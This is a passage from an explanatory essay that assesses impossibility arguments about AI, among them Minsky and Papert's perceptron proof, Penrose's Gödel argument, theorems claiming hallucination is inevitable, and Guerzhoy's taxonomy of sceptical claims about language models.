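György and colleagues believe that better-chosen training can make exact learning possible. In the example, one question about two equal numbers is enough to tell which rule is correct. More generally, they study linear rules, which add up weighted input bits and compare the total with a threshold. They prove that for any linear rule on n bits, some set of at most 2n + 2 examples is enough to teach the rule exactly to a maximum-margin classifier, which places the boundary between "yes" and "no" as far as possible from the examples. For two 50-bit numbers, n is 100, so that is at most 202 examples.

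A teacher must choose this set to suit both the rule and the learner. The researchers expect a neural network to do poorly with so few examples, and note that more powerful learners need larger teaching sets, which may be infeasible to compute. They also suggest letting the learner ask for counterexamples to its current rule, training a separate program to reject wrong answers, and teaching the steps of an algorithm instead of only its results.

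They tested the last idea on logic puzzles that list facts and if-then rules and ask whether a statement follows. A Transformer trained on answers together with the reasoning steps scored 1.0 on new puzzles of the same kind and 0.999 on puzzles generated in a different way. This was much better than training on answers alone, but it was still not exact learning, because a score of 0.999 means about two errors in 2,048 puzzles.

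György and colleagues accept that existing methods might eventually become exact, or at least reliable enough in practice, as developers add data to fix each new kind of failure. They also accept that exactness is hard to verify. Exhaustively testing the program that compares two 50-bit numbers would mean checking 2¹⁰⁰ inputs. People also make mistakes in such comparisons, so a system can be human-like without being exact.

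## How to assess a proof that AI cannot do something

Some impossibility theorems are correct, easy to prove and easy to misread. For example, no program can make every file shorter without losing information. There are eight files of three bits but only seven shorter ones (the empty file, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11), so at least two of the eight would have to shrink to the same file, and nobody could tell which of them it came from. The same argument works for files of any length. Zip programs can still usually cut English text to less than half its size, because the theorem only rules out shortening every file.

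The theorem covers all possible files, but people mostly compress files that contain patterns. Seven questions help find gaps like this between a theorem and the conclusion someone draws from it.

1. Which mathematical object stands for the real task? In the compression theorem, a file is any string of bits, including random strings that nobody would store. This question catches proofs that attach a familiar name to something much broader.

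2. Does the result hold for the source of interest, or only for some source? People easily slide from "every method fails somewhere" to "every method fails here".

3. Does the proof still work if a solved task replaces the disputed one? If so, it proves too much, as the ImageNet version of the Ingenia argument did. It also helps to replace the machine with a person. A limit that applies equally to people is no reason to think machines will fall short of them.

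4. Does success mean being right on every input, or on average? A system that can never be perfect may still be wrong only once in a trillion cases.

5. Which resource does the result limit, and how fast does the requirement grow? This catches arguments that mistake a long search for a shortage of data, or superpolynomial growth for exponential growth.

6. Which assumptions has nobody proved? Some belong to the theorem, such as the assumption that P and NP differ. Others come in only when someone applies it, such as the assumption that a system never looks anything up, and these are often the weaker ones.

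7. What observation would count against the conclusion? If its supporters would explain away any success, their confidence does not come from the theorem.

### Perceptrons

A perceptron is an early kind of neural network. The simplest version multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that single-layer perceptrons cannot compute certain functions. The best-known example is two-bit parity, where the output should be "yes" only when exactly one of the two input bits is 1. Suppose a perceptron with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t could compute this function.

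1. If both bits are 0, the total is 0 and the answer must be "no", so t is at least 0.
2. If only one bit is 1, the answer must be "yes", so w₁ and w₂ are both above t.
3. If both bits are 1, the total is w₁ + w₂, which is above 2t and therefore above t. The perceptron answers "yes", but the correct answer is "no".

The proof relies on no unproved assumptions, and it covers every training method and any amount of data, because no suitable weights exist. It also shows which function a single layer cannot compute. But it applies only to a single layer. A network with two layers can first compute whether at least one bit is 1 and whether both are, and then subtract the second result from the first, which gives the right answer for all four inputs.

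Many people nevertheless took the book as evidence that neural networks in general had little future. Minsky and Papert encouraged this by suggesting that work on networks with more layers would be sterile, though they presented this as an intuitive judgement, not a theorem. Guerzhoy describes a broader reading of the book, that perceptron-like systems cannot tractably represent complex functions at available scales, even with several layers. This reading is about the resources a network needs, which the three steps above do not cover. The multilayer network that learned to label ImageNet photographs in 2012 is good evidence against the broader reading, but not against the theorem.

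### Gödel's theorem and the mind

In his 1989 book *The Emperor's New Mind*, the physicist Roger Penrose used a theorem from logic to argue that no computer program can match human understanding. Kurt Gödel published the theorem in 1931. It concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules from which a computer could list every provable statement. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

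Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent system F that includes basic arithmetic, a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F proved G, it would also prove that G is provable in F, which contradicts G. Since F is consistent, it does not prove G, so G is true.

In outline, Penrose supposes that some program, which we can treat as a formal system F, produces everything a mathematician can establish. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that F's Gödel sentence, G, is true. F cannot prove G, so the mathematician can do something that F cannot. Since this works for any F, Penrose concludes that no program can establish everything mathematicians can.

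The standard reply is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true. F can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, and nobody knows how to find that out for a program as complicated as a human mind.

It can be hard to tell whether even a simple system is consistent. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If we add it to ordinary arithmetic as an axiom, the new system is consistent if the conjecture is true. If the conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample, and a calculation with that number will contradict the axiom. Anyone who could see whether this system is consistent would know whether the conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been trying to settle since 1742.

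The argument also assumes that the program never contradicts itself. Mathematicians make mistakes and sometimes hold inconsistent beliefs, so a program that reasoned as they do might be inconsistent too, in which case Gödel's theorem would not apply to it.

Replacing the machine with a person exposes the same weakness. Consider the sentence "Penrose cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Penrose asserts it, he contradicts himself, but everyone else can see that it is true. This does not show that they have a mental power he lacks. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley made this objection in 1962 to J. R. Lucas's earlier version of the argument.

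Gödel proved a limit on consistent formal systems, and Penrose inferred that human minds escape it. According to Guerzhoy, Penrose allows that thinking may be computation in some sense, but not the kind that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can perform. That hypothesis about the brain needs evidence from physics or neuroscience.

### Hallucination

Language models sometimes produce plausible but false statements, known as hallucinations. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argued in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that nobody can eliminate them. They represent the truth by a function f that gives exactly one correct answer for each input. They say a model hallucinates if, however much it is trained, it disagrees with f on at least one input.

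Their proof uses a technique called diagonalisation. It numbers all the possible inputs and all the models under consideration, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate model. It then defines f so that the correct answer to input 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to input 2 differs from the answers of models 1 and 2, and so on. Model 50 is therefore wrong on input 50 and on every later input.

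The proof builds f from the models' answers, so nothing connects f to facts anyone might ask about. Applied to a pocket calculator that never makes a mistake, the same construction produces a function on which the calculator is always wrong after a certain point, but that function is not arithmetic. Xu and colleagues apply their theorem to real models by saying that the formal world is part of the real world. This shows only that each model gets some function wrong, which is the same gap as in the Ingenia argument.

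Xu and colleagues apply their conclusion only to models used as general problem solvers, and they exempt models that receive information about f from a source other than training examples, such as a database or search engine. They also note that a model can avoid hallucinating by never answering.

They name specific tasks that are too hard for any model that runs in polynomial time. One is to list every string of n letters that can be made from two given letters. For n = 40, the list has about 1.1 trillion entries, so no person could write it out either.

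A model can fail on infinitely many inputs and still rarely be wrong in practice. Suppose the possible questions are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and question k comes up with probability 1/2ᵏ. A model that is wrong on every question after the 20th fails on infinitely many questions, but it gives a wrong answer only about once in a million times. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the proof that every model fails on infinitely many inputs and infers that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional", but the proof does not establish how often models fail.

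Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) turned this observation into a theorem in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They first strengthened the negative result by constructing a single f that every computable model gets wrong on infinitely many inputs. They then proved that, for any f and any source of questions, a learner with enough good examples can make the probability of hallucination as small as desired. Both results can hold because even infinitely many inputs can together come up very rarely.

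The positive result is also easy to overstate. The learner in the proof only memorises its examples, so the data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions, as with any look-up table. Suzuki and colleagues also assume that every answer in the training data is acceptable and that new questions come from the same source as the old ones.

Existing systems often get difficult questions wrong. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports a test with 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and programming, each with two follow-ups. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced with newer models, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it. Diagonalisation does not explain these errors, because it would apply equally to a model that was wrong once in a million questions.

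Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give an explanation that does include a rate. It covers base models, which are trained only to imitate text, and facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, no learner can work it out from other people's birthdays. The share of training examples about people who appear exactly once is a good estimate of how often a new question will be about someone who never appeared.

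Suppose a model trains on 100 million correct examples about birthdays, and 20% of them concern people who appear only once. The theorem implies, with 99% confidence, that the model will give a false birthday at least about 18% of the time. This holds for any training method as long as the model is calibrated, which roughly means that the answers it treats as likely appear as often in its output as in the training text. Training a model to imitate text tends to make it calibrated, because a simple adjustment to an uncalibrated model's probabilities would improve the imitation.

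The lower bound holds only for calibrated models. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It never hallucinates, so they conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that hallucinations persist after further training because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. If tests deducted nine points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 90% sure. Developers can check this explanation by changing the scoring and seeing whether models hallucinate less.

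However, a model that says "I don't know" more often can also withhold correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time. To reduce this to 5% by declining to answer, the model also had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) therefore treats the problem as a trade-off between avoiding errors and guaranteeing answers to a wide range of questions.

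The meaning of "hallucination" differs between theorems. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is any statement that the source of training documents can produce. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it made a true statement that isn't in Wikipedia.

The table compares these results with the Ingenia Theorem, which is the only one of the five that rests on an unproved mathematical assumption.

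| Result | What fails, and where | How the result judges success | What would count against the wider conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingenia Theorem | Every fast learner, on some source | Average margin over chance | A fast learner that beats chance on human behaviour |
| Minsky and Papert | Every single-layer perceptron, on a named function | Every input | A multilayer network that learns complex tasks |
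| Gödel, as used by Penrose | Every consistent formal system with basic arithmetic, on a true sentence | Every true sentence | A program that does mathematics as well as people do |
| Xu and colleagues | Every model, on some function | Every input | A useful model whose errors are too rare to matter |
| Kalai and colleagues | Every calibrated base model, on facts without a pattern | Average error rate | Hallucinations that stay as common when tests stop rewarding guesses |

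### Guerzhoy's taxonomy

Most sceptical arguments about AI come without a theorem, which makes it harder to tell what would support or refute them. Guerzhoy's 2026 taxonomy sorts them by the kind of limit they imply for language models. Some imply that human-level language is uncomputable, intractable or unlearnable, in the senses given at the start. Others hold that it is not representable, meaning that language models cannot express a suitable program, however they are trained. The rest hold that human language is not a computational process at all, so looking for a program is a category error.

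Guerzhoy also separates claims that a task is uncomputable or intractable from claims that it may be, since only the first kind needs a proof. For example, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that thinking requires a solution to the "frame problem", which is roughly how to work out what a change does and does not affect. The general problem is intractable, but Fodor did not claim that people always solve it exactly, so Guerzhoy reads him as saying only that human-level language may be intractable.

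Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many arguments that seem to be about something else are about learnability. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for instance, has argued that human-level language requires a world model, an internal representation of how the world works, and that language models have none. But mathematicians have shown that sufficiently large neural networks can represent a very wide range of functions. Guerzhoy concludes that the issue is whether a network can learn a world model from text.

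Classifying an argument this way helps to identify relevant evidence. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller noted that the language model GPT-2 could not complete "Three plus five equals", and argued that the problem was beyond any model trained only on text. GPT-3 soon managed such sums. Guerzhoy suggests that if the claim was about learnability, either scaling had not yet reached its limits or text alone is enough to learn something like a world model. Bender and Koller also held that models cannot in principle learn meaning from training on text. Guerzhoy classes that as a category error argument, and correct sums do not refute it.

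His finding depends partly on how he reads the arguments. By default, he treats any claim that language models lack a particular mechanism as a claim about learnability. Someone who thinks the necessary network would be impossibly large could reasonably treat the same claim as one about representation, because the theorems about what networks can represent do not guarantee a feasible size. Even with this default, only about five of the 14 or so arguments he discusses fall mainly under learnability, and he offers more than one reading of several others.

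Guerzhoy is also a party to the dispute over the Ingenia Theorem, and his main example of the taxonomy's usefulness is his own criticism of van Rooij and colleagues. He acknowledges that translating informal arguments into formal claims loses nuance. The classification may still be right, but it would be more convincing if people with different views independently sorted the same arguments and got similar results.

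### What impossibility results are good for

The theorem about files helps anyone writing a compression program, because it shows that the program must exploit some pattern in the files, such as "th" being more common than "qz" in English. Impossibility results about learning can likewise show what a successful method must add. Minsky and Papert proved that a network needs more than a single layer of weights to compute parity. The lower bound for methods that learn parity from averages shows that a faster learner needs something else, such as individual examples or intermediate steps.

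Suzuki and colleagues use a no-free-lunch theorem like this. It implies that a learner which assumes nothing about the correct answers may need exponentially many examples. They explicitly deny that language models need this much data in practice. They conclude that a proof that a learner can succeed with realistic amounts of data has to assume something about natural language, and that a method has to exploit such properties to do much better than memorising.

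If the Ingenia Theorem is read as a claim about all samplable sources, it can guide research in a similar way. A fast learner of human behaviour would have to rely on a property that distinguishes human behaviour from Hirahara's encrypted shares. Researchers can look for that property or try to show that it does not exist.

The theorem about birthdays is the most useful in practice. More training on the same text cannot supply a birthday that the text does not contain. A developer can reduce false birthdays only by adding new data, letting the model look birthdays up, or training it to say when it doesn't know.
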